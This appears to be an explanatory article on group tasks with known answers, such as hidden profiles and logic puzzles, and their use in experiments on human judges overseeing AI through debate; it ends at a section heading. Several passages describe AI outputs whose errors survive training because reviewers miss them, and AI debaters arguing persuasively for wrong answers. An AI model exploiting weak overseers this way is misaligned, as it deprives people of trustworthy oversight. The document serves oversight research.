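# Hidden profiles and other group tasks with a known answer: choosing and building them for experiments on judgement and AI oversight

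## What a group task with a known answer can measure

Psychologists who study group judgement give a small group, often three to six people, a problem to solve or a choice to make. They compare the group's conclusion with what its members would have concluded on their own. In a group task with a known answer, the experimenter decides beforehand which conclusion counts as correct, and researchers call that answer the ground truth. The best-known task of this kind, the hidden profile, comes from work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus in the early 1980s. More recently, AI safety researchers have taken an interest in these tasks because they want to know how well people, alone or together, can check the work of AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

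### Why the experimenter must fix the answer first

Suppose four managers spend half an hour discussing which of two candidates to hire, and end up in full agreement and more confident than when they started. Nobody can say that the discussion improved their judgement without knowing which candidate was better. The experimenter has to establish the right answer before the discussion, because hearing the group's reasons could influence the choice.

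Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, make a similar point about experiments in which AI systems argue in front of people. On a question of opinion, an experimenter can see beliefs change but cannot tell whether judgement improved. But experiments with a ground truth tend to leave out topics on which people hold strong views, such as party politics, because these often have no agreed answer. Some subjects that look like matters of taste can still be used if the question has a factual answer. In the experiment behind *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, groups of five discussed paintings they had never seen before and had to estimate the market price.

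Agreement is a risky substitute for a known answer, because the majority answer can get worse as a group grows. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* describes an experiment in which researchers took answers that online workers had given separately and found the majority answer for groups of up to 25. One test used syllogisms in which people's beliefs interfere with the logic. An example of this type would be: all fish can swim, trout can swim, therefore trout are fish. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would make dolphins fish. On these items the majority answer got markedly worse as the group grew, although on a broader test of reasoning errors it got better.

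The arithmetic behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 25 people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 85 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 15 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the votes would see equally large majorities in both cases.

Confidence is a useful guide to accuracy in some settings but not in others, and an experimenter needs a known answer to find out which. Groups generally report more confidence than individuals who work alone, and *Multiple Team Membership, Performance, and Confidence in Estimation Tasks* points out that when people cannot check an answer, their confidence in it probably decides whether they act on it. Yet earlier work cited in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* found that confidence tracked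 how likely a person was to give the same answer again, rather than how likely the answer was to be right. Carro and colleagues found that people who questioned a single AI adviser became more confident, while their share of correct answers went from 51 to 49 per cent. In the same study, though, confidence did help to indicate accuracy once people had read an argument between two AI systems. Judgements held with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for all judgements.

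The answer key can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started with 90 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, and had to drop 11, some of which had more than one defensible answer. The reference answer to a question on metal fatigue, for example, assumed ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates three possible causes of a wrong mark: the model erred, the grader failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was defective. A group of people that reasons well towards an answer missing from the key will likewise be scored as a failure. Setting the key in advance guards against hindsight, but it doesn't ensure that the key is correct.

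### Three ways to secure a known answer

An experimenter can write all the relevant facts and distribute them among the group's members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a small example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating pieces of evidence, and each also knows a different exonerating piece. Each person therefore sees two pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence, and leans towards guilty. Together they have three pieces for innocence and two for guilt, so the ground truth is "not guilty".

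The two incriminating pieces are shared information, which every member has before discussion. The exonerating pieces are unshared information, each of which only one member has. In a hidden profile such as this one, each member's own facts favour a worse option, while the pooled facts favour the best one. Without discussion, the members would vote unanimously to convict the suspect. They can get it right only by telling each other what they know, and people are poor at this. In a meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts.

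The experimenter can instead set a problem whose answer follows from rules that everyone accepts, such as those of arithmetic or logic. The trout syllogism is an example. All the members see the same material, but they may lack the insight needed to solve the problem. A member who has that insight can prove the answer to the others. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reviews research finding that, on such problems, a single correct member can persuade a mistaken majority. In those studies, the strength of the argument predicted whether the majority changed its mind, but the speaker's confidence did not.

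The remaining method is to plant a flaw in a document. For example, a report on a drug trial might state on its first page that 30 of 120 patients improved, then four pages later base its recommendation on an improvement rate of 30 per cent, when the right figure is 25. Participants accept or reject somebody else's answer, much as an auditor or a peer reviewer does, instead of producing their own. The experimenter knows where the planted error is, but may not know of other mistakes in the report. A reader who correctly objects to one of those will appear to be wrong.

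### Groups that talk and groups that do not

*Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI* reports that participants got 73.7 per cent of problems right in the group condition and 56.3 per cent when working alone. The difference need not be due to discussion, because three people have three chances of finding the answer and would probably beat one person even without talking to each other. The fair comparison for a group that talks is a nominal group, meaning the same number of people who work alone and whose answers the experimenter combines afterwards.

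A claim that discussion helped means little unless the experimenter says how the separate answers used for comparison were combined. The fMRI researchers used the formula *S* = 1 − *F*^*m*, where *F* is the probability that one person fails, *m* is the number of people and *S* is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. With the study's average failure rate of 0.437 and three people, *S* is about 0.92, and the talking groups did badly by that standard. But the formula counts a success whenever any member has the right answer, which assumes that someone would always recognise it. A majority vote among three equally able people who err independently would be right only about 59 per cent of the time, and the talking groups did better than that.

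*Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* reports that, in a NASA survival exercise where the answer was a ranking, groups that talked did better than individuals but no better than a mechanical combination of the rankings people had made before discussion. The timing of the measurements matters too. When Carro and colleagues had judges discuss a case, they recorded each judge's answer three times: before reading the AI systems' arguments, after reading them, and after three to ten minutes of discussion with the other judges. Accuracy was 52, 63 and 62 per cent. The rise after reading was not statistically significant after correction, and accuracy did not rise further after discussion. Without the middle measurement, an experimenter would have credited the discussion with any effect of the reading.

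### Judges who know less than the system they judge

Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts. The system produces an answer or a piece of code, a person rates it, and training makes the approved kind of output more likely. This works as long as the judge (the person, panel or weaker AI model that gives the verdict) can tell good work from bad. It may not work when the system writes a program the judge cannot follow, or a proof in a field the judge never studied. Researchers call the problem of supervising across such a gap in knowledge or skill "scalable oversight".

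One proposed aid is debate, in which two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of an assistant that advises on holidays, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can weigh both. The hope is that judges can follow and check arguments they could never have constructed. Irving and Askell also warn that a judge with a strong bias may reward whichever debater plays to it, in which case debate would amplify the bias.

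Which of these happens depends on people, and Irving and Askell argued that machine-learning researchers lacked the training to find out, so they called for social scientists. Because the AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters, a human judge and no AI. They drew on forecasting research, which had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and that practice and teamwork improve them further. They suggested that there might likewise be "superjudges" to find or train. They also asked whether teams judge better than individuals, and whether a team should vote or talk.

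They also saw that nobody can measure whether debate works on the questions it is meant to settle, because those questions have no other source of truth. They therefore began with questions whose answer the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

The part of their case that relied on AI being weak no longer holds, because AI systems now argue fluently. Carro and colleagues, for example, used one of Anthropic's Claude models for both debaters. The questions about the judge are still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets them out under the heading "systematic human error". It describes a model shaped by the verdicts of raters who know less than it does and have limited attention, biases and blind spots. It assumes that the quality of each output can be known in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. Its open questions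 include whether to weight raters by their confidence, whether to pool several raters, and whether raters should discuss a case before they score it.

Pooling many verdicts tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't cancel systematic errors that most raters share, as the syllogisms showed. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise.

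Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, show how a rise in overall accuracy can obscure such an error. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the sort that arise in AI oversight, each with a reference answer, and combined the raters in nominal groups of three. The groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with one form of AI help, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, which are the cases an overseer is there for, the groups' accuracy fell from 36 to 22 per cent with this help. The comparison is observational, so the help may not be the whole cause.

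### What a task must contain

Irving and Askell listed nine requirements for debate experiments, some firm and some only desirable, that a task should meet if its results are to apply to such a judge. The experimenter must know the true answer. The judge must not know it, and must find the false answer plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge needs some facts to check, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw. No debater should have room to write out a complete proof, and a liar's voice or hesitation should not reveal the lie. The other three requirements are a large enough supply of questions and people, a link to known biases, and realism.

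Irving and Askell warned that these requirements conflict, above all because a question must be easy enough to have a certain answer and hard enough for a judge to get wrong. Shi and colleagues wanted reference answers that were at least 90 per cent accurate and questions on which an AI model scored below 70 per cent. They reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks and ended up with eight datasets.

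The experimenter still has to choose which wrong answers to show the judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A panel that finds a flaw the experimenter chose by hand might well miss the kind that survives training. The gap in ability between the judge and the AI system matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite an earlier study of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

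Accuracy on one task, at one gap, therefore poorly predicts accuracy on other tasks or at other gaps. Irving and Askell thought that comparisons might carry over better, such as a finding that one form of debate is reliably better than another. That seems a reasonable hope, but the flaws in the task would still have to resemble the ones a judge will meet, and nobody has a sample of the flaws that every reviewer has missed.

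## Choosing between problems with a provable answer and matters of judgement

An experimenter may know the right answer to a question even though nobody in the group can prove it. In the groups that estimated the price of unfamiliar paintings, a member whose guess happened to be right had no way to show the others why. With a faulty syllogism, anyone who sees the fault can point it out. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues arranged group tasks on a scale according to how far such proof is possible, and Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) describe its two ends in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*. An intellective task has an answer that people can show to be correct within mathematics, logic, science or the rules of a language. A judgemental task calls for an evaluation, say of a poem or a politician's conduct, and has no generally accepted right answer.

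Where a task falls between a provable answer and a matter of judgement affects how many members must be right before the group is right. One may be enough on an arithmetic problem, whereas the larger faction usually gets its way on a question of taste. Even when the experimenter knows the correct answer, a group may decide as it would on a question of taste, because its members cannot see the answer key.

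### What a member needs to prove the answer

Laughlin and Ellis proposed in 1986 that a member can prove a correct answer to the rest of the group when four conditions hold. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, list them:

1. The members share a system for deciding what counts as correct.
2. The group has enough information to find the correct answer.
3. Members who did not find the answer can recognise it when somebody presents it.
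4. The member who has the answer also has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Kerr and colleagues use Galileo to show what happens without a shared system. He could show that moons circled Jupiter, but his inquisitors took it as settled that everything revolved around the earth, so by their standards he had proved nothing. Disagreement over a single word can have the same effect. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave students a problem about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it depends on whether Linda is married, but the correct answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, married Paul is looking at her.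 In one group, a member had worked this out and the others understood the logic, but the group rejected "yes" because a widower or somebody in a civil union might be neither married nor unmarried.

When information is missing, a member can be right without being able to prove it. In a letters-to-numbers problem, ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the group has to work out which letter stands for which digit. The group proposes sums, and the experimenter gives the answers in letters. If the group learns that A + B = F, a member may correctly suspect that A is 1, but the sum fits many other codes. If it learns that A + A = A, anyone can prove that A is 0. In a hidden profile, the members have enough facts between them, but nobody can make the full case for the best option until the others mention their unshared information.

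Some groups contain a correct member whose argument the others cannot follow. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which the children had presumably never learned. Without that concept, the arguments for the wrong answer made more sense.

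Massolo and colleagues found a similar difficulty with formal logic, which textbooks treat as a model case of an intellective task. They asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms followed from the premises. About half worked alone and the rest in groups of three to five. On valid syllogisms, groups were right 81 per cent of the time and individuals 68 per cent. But two of the invalid syllogisms, like the one about trout, had believable conclusions that did not follow. Individuals rejected an average of 1.22 of these two, and groups 0.99. The statistical test counted all 120 people in groups as separate observations although each group gave one agreed answer, so the evidence that groups did worse is weaker than the reported significance level suggests. In a second study, with 115 students, groups again improved on valid syllogisms but not significantly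 on invalid ones. A provable answer was evidently not enough, perhaps because members who all agreed that a conclusion was true saw no reason to look for the fault in the argument.

The member who has the answer must also be able to explain it, and somebody who guessed correctly cannot. With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter will record lucky guessers as correct members who failed to persuade the group, when they had no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues therefore used open answers or asked for written reasons, and counted a "yes" to the question about Paul and Linda as correct only if the reason was sound.

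All four conditions are matters of degree, and they depend on the people as well as the problem. Non-mathematicians may have to take on trust a proof that mathematicians find obvious. Instructions can also move a task along the scale between judgement and provable answer, for example when an experimenter tells a group that a mystery can be solved.

### Predicting the group's answer from its members' answers

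A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group answer for every possible split of opinion before discussion, such as when some members start out right and others wrong. The psychologist James Davis introduced the method in 1973, and Kerr and colleagues set out its mathematics.

The simplest case has two possible answers, right and wrong. Each person is right with probability *p*, and the experimenter forms groups of *r* people at random. The probability that exactly *k* members of a group start with the right answer is

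*π*(*k*) = [*r*! / (*k*! (*r* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*r* − *k*)

If *d*(*k*) is the probability that a group with *k* correct members gives the correct answer, the expected share of correct groups is

*P* = *π*(0)*d*(0) + *π*(1)*d*(1) + … + *π*(*r*)*d*(*r*)

The decision scheme is the list of values from *d*(0) to *d*(*r*). Five schemes are common in the literature:

- Truth wins: one correct member is enough, so *d*(*k*) = 1 whenever *k* is at least 1. The sum then reduces to *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*, which is the fMRI researchers' formula in other symbols.
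- Truth-supported wins: a correct member needs one ally, so *d*(*k*) = 1 whenever *k* is at least 2. This gives *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r* − *rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1).
- Strict majority: *d*(*k*) = 1 only when *k* is more than half of *r*.
- Proportionality: *d*(*k*) = *k*/*r*, which makes groups exactly as accurate as individuals, so *P* = *p*.
- Equiprobability: every answer that has at least one supporter is equally likely to win, so *d*(*k*) = 1/2 in any divided group.

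This example uses groups of four and a problem that 20 per cent of people can solve alone. The table shows how often each starting position occurs and the chance of a correct group answer under each scheme.

| Correct members at the start | Share of groups | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Strict majority | Proportionality | Equiprobability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.96% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
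| 1 | 40.96% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15.36% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected share of correct groups | | 59% | 18% | 3% | 20% | 30% |

The same people, with the same individual ability, would get 59 per cent of group answers right if one correct member could always persuade the others, and 3 per cent if the majority always prevailed. (If groups split two against two settled the matter by tossing a coin, the majority figure would rise to 10 per cent.)

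An experimenter can work backwards from the observed rate to the scheme. With 50 such groups, truth wins predicts about 30 correct answers, truth-supported wins about 9, and a strict majority 1 or 2. A result of 28 would fit truth wins but no other scheme in the table. A result of 9 would be harder to interpret, because proportionality predicts 10. The experimenter would then need to know each member's answer before the discussion and look at the groups that started with exactly one correct member. None of these groups should succeed under truth-supported wins, but about a quarter should under proportionality.

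The prediction also depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. If the true individual rate were 15 per cent, truth wins would predict 48 per cent correct groups, and at 25 per cent it would predict 68 per cent. Hard problems distinguish the schemes better, because the predictions converge when most individuals are right. At *p* = 0.8, truth wins predicts almost 100 per cent correct groups of four and truth-supported wins predicts 97 per cent, a difference too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

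Real problems often have several wrong answers, and then the experimenter has to follow each of them. There are (*n* + *r* − 1)! / (*r*! (*n* − 1)!) ways for *r* people to divide among *n* answers. A 12-person jury that chooses between guilty and not guilty can begin in 13 ways. If a share *p*₁ of individuals prefer the first answer, *p*₂ the second and so on, then a group starts with *r*₁ supporters of the first, *r*₂ of the second and so on with probability

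[*r*! / (*r*₁! *r*₂! … *r*ₙ!)] × *p*₁^*r*₁ × *p*₂^*r*₂ × … × *p*ₙ^*r*ₙ

Kerr and colleagues put these probabilities in a row vector, *π*, and the decision scheme in a matrix, *D*, with one row for each starting division and one column for each group answer. The distribution of group answers is then *P* = *πD*. The extra detail matters when the wrong answers differ. In a group of four, two correct members are tied with the other two if those two made the same mistake, but are the largest faction if they made different ones.

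In the evidence Kerr and colleagues reviewed, schemes in which the majority wins had the widest support and fitted attitudes, bets and jury verdicts well. "Truth wins" fitted problems whose answers were easy to demonstrate, and "truth-supported wins" fitted some whose answers were harder to demonstrate. Equiprobability may apply where members are very unsure or care little about the outcome. Kerr and colleagues knew of no task on which groups had followed strict proportionality. It is still a useful baseline, because any scheme that gives large factions more than their share of influence will exaggerate whatever most individuals already think.

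### Experiments on whether a good argument is enough

The Wason selection task is the most famous example of a problem on which groups outdo their members. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4, but the correct choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

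Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998) in which 10 to 20 per cent of people solved this task alone and 70 to 80 per cent solved it when they could discuss it in small groups. Massolo and colleagues list two later studies with smaller gains, from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent. For groups of four, truth wins predicts 59 per cent when 20 per cent of individuals are right and 34 per cent when 10 per cent are. The 63 per cent result is close to that prediction. Rates of 70 or 80 per cent are too high for groups of four unless some groups found the answer in discussion when no member had it beforehand.

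A high rate of correct group answers does not show whether people changed their minds because they understood an argument or because they deferred to somebody who sounded sure. Trouche and colleagues ran four experiments to separate these explanations.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which invites a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student must find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. After answering each problem, students read a printed argument from an earlier participant for either the right answer or the tempting one. Students who were wrong read an argument for the right answer 40 times and adopted that answer 18 times (45 per cent). None of the students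 who were right changed their answer in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one. Confidence could hardly explain the difference, because the printed arguments carried no tone of voice and the researchers had chosen ones without phrases such as "it's obvious".

The second experiment used the problem about Paul and Linda and recruited 215 people online. The analysis covered 19 people who had solved it with a sound reason and 166 who had wrongly said that nobody could tell. Each read an argument against their answer. None of the 19 changed their minds, but 65 of the 166 did, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer changed about as often as those who had been less sure (42 and 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance).

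Three follow-up tests addressed other explanations. In the first, people read arguments for both answers, and 21 of the 50 who had been wrong changed their answer. In the second, the researchers replaced their hand-picked argument with five drawn at random from earlier participants, and 41 of 83 people changed. In the third, they kept the arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at someone who was *also* married, which made the argument for "yes" invalid and "cannot be determined" correct. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the invalid argument. Researchers studying oversight could use this design to show judges the same AI-written argument with two versions of a problem, one in which the argument holds and one in which it fails. Judges who respond to the argument's style would accept it both times.

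But the arguments for wrong answers in these experiments were weak. They came from people who had made a common mistake and explained their reasoning in a sentence or two. A capable AI system arguing for a wrong answer could choose the most persuasive error available and anticipate the objections. So the fact that nobody abandoned a right answer here is poor evidence of how judges would do against such a system.

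In the third experiment, 98 students in Neuchâtel solved the same problem alone and then in groups of three to five. After exclusions, 19 of 87 students (22 per cent) had the right answer alone, and 14 of 22 groups (64 per cent) had it after discussion. Eleven of the groups included at least one member who had been right alone, and all 11 succeeded. In five of them, a single member persuaded peers who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. The group that quibbled over "not married" was excluded, and counting it as a failure would mean that 11 of 12 groups with a correct member succeeded.

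The overall rate is close to the 63 per cent that truth wins predicts for groups of four at this level of individual ability, but this is partly by luck. Only half the groups had a correct member, fewer than random assignment would produce on average, while another three groups found the answer together after every member had started with "cannot be determined". Truth wins does not account for such discoveries, and an experimenter who compared only the overall rates would have missed them.

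Afterwards the students worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same logic with different content. The other looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so that people who had only learned to say "yes" would fail. Thirty-four of the 87 students solved both, including 31 of the 55 who had left the discussion with the right answer. This suggests that more than half of those 55 had understood the reasoning and had not just gone along with it.

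The fourth experiment tested the same question with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten, using three arithmetic problems. In one, the children had to say how long four birds would take to fly around a mountain if three birds took 30 minutes (also 30 minutes). In another, they had to say how many books were on a shelf if a girl's favourite was 33rd from the left and 44th from the right (76, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice). On these two problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member gave the right answer. In 12 of the 15, the correct child was not the single most confident member, and 11 of those 12 groups still succeeded. On a later version of each problem, children who had met the right answer in discussion did about as well as children to whom the experimenter had explained it. The results for the third problem were different.

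### When the most confident member wins

In that problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector spent €140 and received €160. Many people say €10, because they count buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss that cancels the first gain. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member got the problem right. In four groups the correct side was less confident on average than the others, and three of those groups chose a wrong answer. These numbers are tiny, but Trouche and colleagues note that Johnson and Torcivia found much the same in 1967 with pairs of adults, using a horse instead of a stamp.

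The children who were right had usually added and subtracted correctly and could say so. They apparently could not explain why the rival answer was wrong, which is harder. In a related study of undergraduates that Trouche and colleagues cite, 46 per cent gave the tempting wrong answer when the trader bought and sold one object twice, compared with 12 per cent when there were two different objects, although the arithmetic was identical. A seemingly trivial change in wording can therefore change how easily one group member can convince another.

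Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, gave pairs a range of problems and found that confidence matters even in ordinary mathematics. On easy mathematical problems, according to Trouche and colleagues, the more confident partner was right in 24 pairs, and all 24 adopted that partner's answer. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of them adopted the wrong answer. Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective problems than on judgemental ones, the opposite of what one would expect if proof decided which answer people adopted.

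Aramovich and Larson (2013), using similar problems, reported that people who were right tended to be more confident, but that confidence swayed preferences during discussion whether or not the answer was correct. They found that this happens partly because a member who alone had the right answer, but was unsure of it, often did not mention it, so the group had no chance to be persuaded.

Trouche and colleagues offer two replies. Some of the unsure members who had the right answer in multiple-choice experiments may have guessed, in which case they had no argument to give. And some problems never met the conditions for proof, even if the experimenter had called them provable. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes "truth wins" hard to refute if researchers decide only after a failure that a problem was not demonstrable enough. The 12 pairs in Zarnoth and Sniezek's experiment also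 bear on "truth wins" only where the less confident partner was right, because when both partners were wrong, neither had a correct answer to argue for.

Trouche and colleagues looked for problems on which argument was most likely to succeed, and they present their results as evidence of what people can do under good conditions. The experiments on confidence show what people do when conditions are less good. On the present evidence, a short, clear proof usually persuades a group even when a more confident member disagrees, but an answer that takes effort to defend often does not. Work that an AI system produces for human review is more likely to resemble the stamp problem than the bat and ball. An experimenter who wants to know whether argument or confidence is swaying a group should record each member's answer, reasons and confidence before the discussion, and then look at the groups in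 which the correct member was not the most confident. There may be few such groups, since even the experiment with the Neuchâtel students had only four.

### When a group beats its best member

Truth wins describes a group that does as well as its best member, but on some tasks groups do better. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment with the coding task described above, in which individuals and groups of two to five people tried to work out which letter stood for which digit. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of people working alone. They also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more about the code at once. Groups of three did better than pairs, and adding a fourth or fifth member made no further difference.

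*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) repeated the comparison with 90 students in Chicago, who worked alone, in 15 pairs or in 10 groups of three. In each round, participants proposed a sum and learned the answer in letters. They then proposed a value for one letter, such as A = 1, and learned whether it was right. They could also submit a complete code. They had ten rounds, and the researchers recorded a score of 11 for anyone who had not solved the problem. Groups of three needed 6.7 rounds on average, compared with 8.5 for the best members of nominal groups of three. Pairs needed 8.87 rounds, the same as the better of two individuals.

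This may be partly because larger groups caught more of their own mistakes. Sixty per cent of people working alone proposed a sum that gave no new information because it repeated or rearranged an earlier one. So did 53 per cent of pairs but only 20 per cent of groups of three, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Groups of three also chose more informative sums. Their results in an average round were enough to work out 1.64 letters, against 1.18 for the best individuals.

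A decision scheme that treats the group as choosing among its members' finished answers cannot account for this. The letters-to-numbers problem consists of many small steps, and members can check each one as they go. One person can propose a sum, another can notice that it is redundant, and a third can draw the inference. That makes the problem a better model than the bat and ball for a panel checking a long piece of work. But ten groups of three is a small sample. The experimenter also gave truthful feedback after every guess, whereas a panel checking an AI system's proof would have nobody to tell it whether each step was right.

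### How much the choice of task changes the result

Most experiments on groups use one task, and the results so far suggest that the choice of task can determine the outcome. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect is. They collected 102 tasks from published experiments and described each on 24 dimensions. A panel of 121 trained online workers rated the tasks on 23 of these, and the researchers coded the last one. Several dimensions are separate questions based on Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, including whether others would recognise the correct answer once somebody explained it and whether the problem contains enough information to find a valid solution.

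Hu and colleagues chose 20 varied tasks, built each at three levels of complexity, and recruited 1,231 people to do them alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each group with nominal groups, which were sets of the same number of people who had worked alone. Groups did better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group in 93 per cent of the 120 group conditions, but better than the best member in only 26 per cent. Depending on the task and condition, their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better.

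If a researcher had used only one of these tasks, their conclusion about groups would have depended on which one they picked. When the task was to make words from a set of letters, groups beat the best individual. When it was to assign students to rooms under various constraints, groups beat the average individual but not the best one. In Whac-a-Mole, a game where players hit targets as they appear, groups had no advantage. Difficulty had no consistent effect. Making the room problem harder increased groups' advantage over the average individual, but making Whac-a-Mole harder reduced it.

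The researchers next tested whether they could predict the advantage of groups on a new task. They fitted statistical models to 15 tasks and tested them on the other five. A model based on traditional categories, such as "intellective" and "generating ideas", did no better than a model that used no information about the task. The model with all 24 dimensions did better, with a typical error of 0.28 in predicting how groups would compare with the best individual, against 0.37 for the model based on categories.

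The most useful predictor was how far a task had a demonstrably correct answer, a measure that combined seven of the dimensions. This supports Laughlin's scale but counts against using it to sort tasks into two types. Room assignment has a best solution that a computer can find, yet groups did not beat their best individual at it. Making words and writing advertisements both count as generating ideas, but groups beat their best individual only at making words. Members can quickly check whether a suggested word is valid, whereas they argue about what will make an advertisement appeal to readers.

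The study cannot show that demonstrability itself produced these differences. Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random, but they did not vary one feature of a task while holding the others constant, and they had only five held-out tasks. The crowd workers also rated each general kind of task, not the particular version that participants saw, and the stamp problem shows how much two versions can differ even when the arithmetic is the same.

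The safest design for an experiment on judges uses several tasks that differ in how easily a correct member can prove the answer, and measures this for each item instead of inferring it from the task's label. The method of Trouche and colleagues is practical for a pilot study. The experimenter shows people who got the item wrong a short argument for the right answer, shows people who got it right an argument for the wrong one, and measures what proportion of each group change their minds. If the proportions are similar, a discussion of that item will probably favour whichever side starts with more members or more confidence. Such items may still be useful, since a judge of advanced AI work will meet many of them, but the experimenter needs to know beforehand that discussion is unlikely to lead the group to the right answer.

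## How to build a hidden profile

The same facts can make a group decision easy or very hard, depending on which members receive them. To build a hidden profile, an experimenter chooses a set of options, asks outside raters how good or bad each fact about them is, and fixes the totals so that one option is best. The experimenter then withholds facts from individual members until each member's set favours an option other than the best one. Stasser and Titus (1985) worked out this procedure in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, and later researchers have mostly varied it.

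### Seven facts against four

Stasser and Titus explained the idea with three people who must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing, so anyone who knew them all would choose A. They compared four ways of distributing these facts:

| Distribution | Shared facts | Unshared facts | What each member sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 7 for A, 4 for B | None | 7 for A, 4 for B |
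| Unbiased | 1 for A, 1 for B | 6 for A (two each), 3 for B (one each) | 3 for A, 2 for B |
| Mildly biased | 4 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A (one each) | 5 for A, 4 for B |
| Severely biased | 1 for A, 4 for B | 6 for A (two each) | 3 for A, 4 for B |

When all the facts are shared, everyone starts out favouring A, and discussion can do little more than reassure them. In the unbiased distribution, each person knows less, but A still leads by roughly the same proportion. In the mildly biased one, A's lead shrinks from three facts to one, but discussion can only widen it because the unshared facts all favour A.

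The severely biased distribution is a hidden profile. It differs from the mildly biased one only in that three more of the facts for A are unshared, but everyone now has more facts for B than for A. The group would need very little discussion to correct this. If each person mentioned one of their two unshared facts, everyone would know five facts for A and four for B.

A little algebra tells the experimenter how much to withhold. Suppose *a* facts favour A, of which *s* are shared, and the experimenter divides the rest equally among *r* members. Each member then sees *s* + (*a* − *s*)/*r* facts for A. If all *b* facts for B are shared, members will lean towards B when

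*s* + (*a* − *s*)/*r* < *b*

With seven facts for A, four for B and three group members, *s* must be less than 2.5. Sharing two of the facts for A would leave five to divide among three people, so two of them would see four facts for each option and have no reason to prefer B. Sharing one leaves six, or two each, so every member sees three facts for A and four for B.

### From ratings to information sheets

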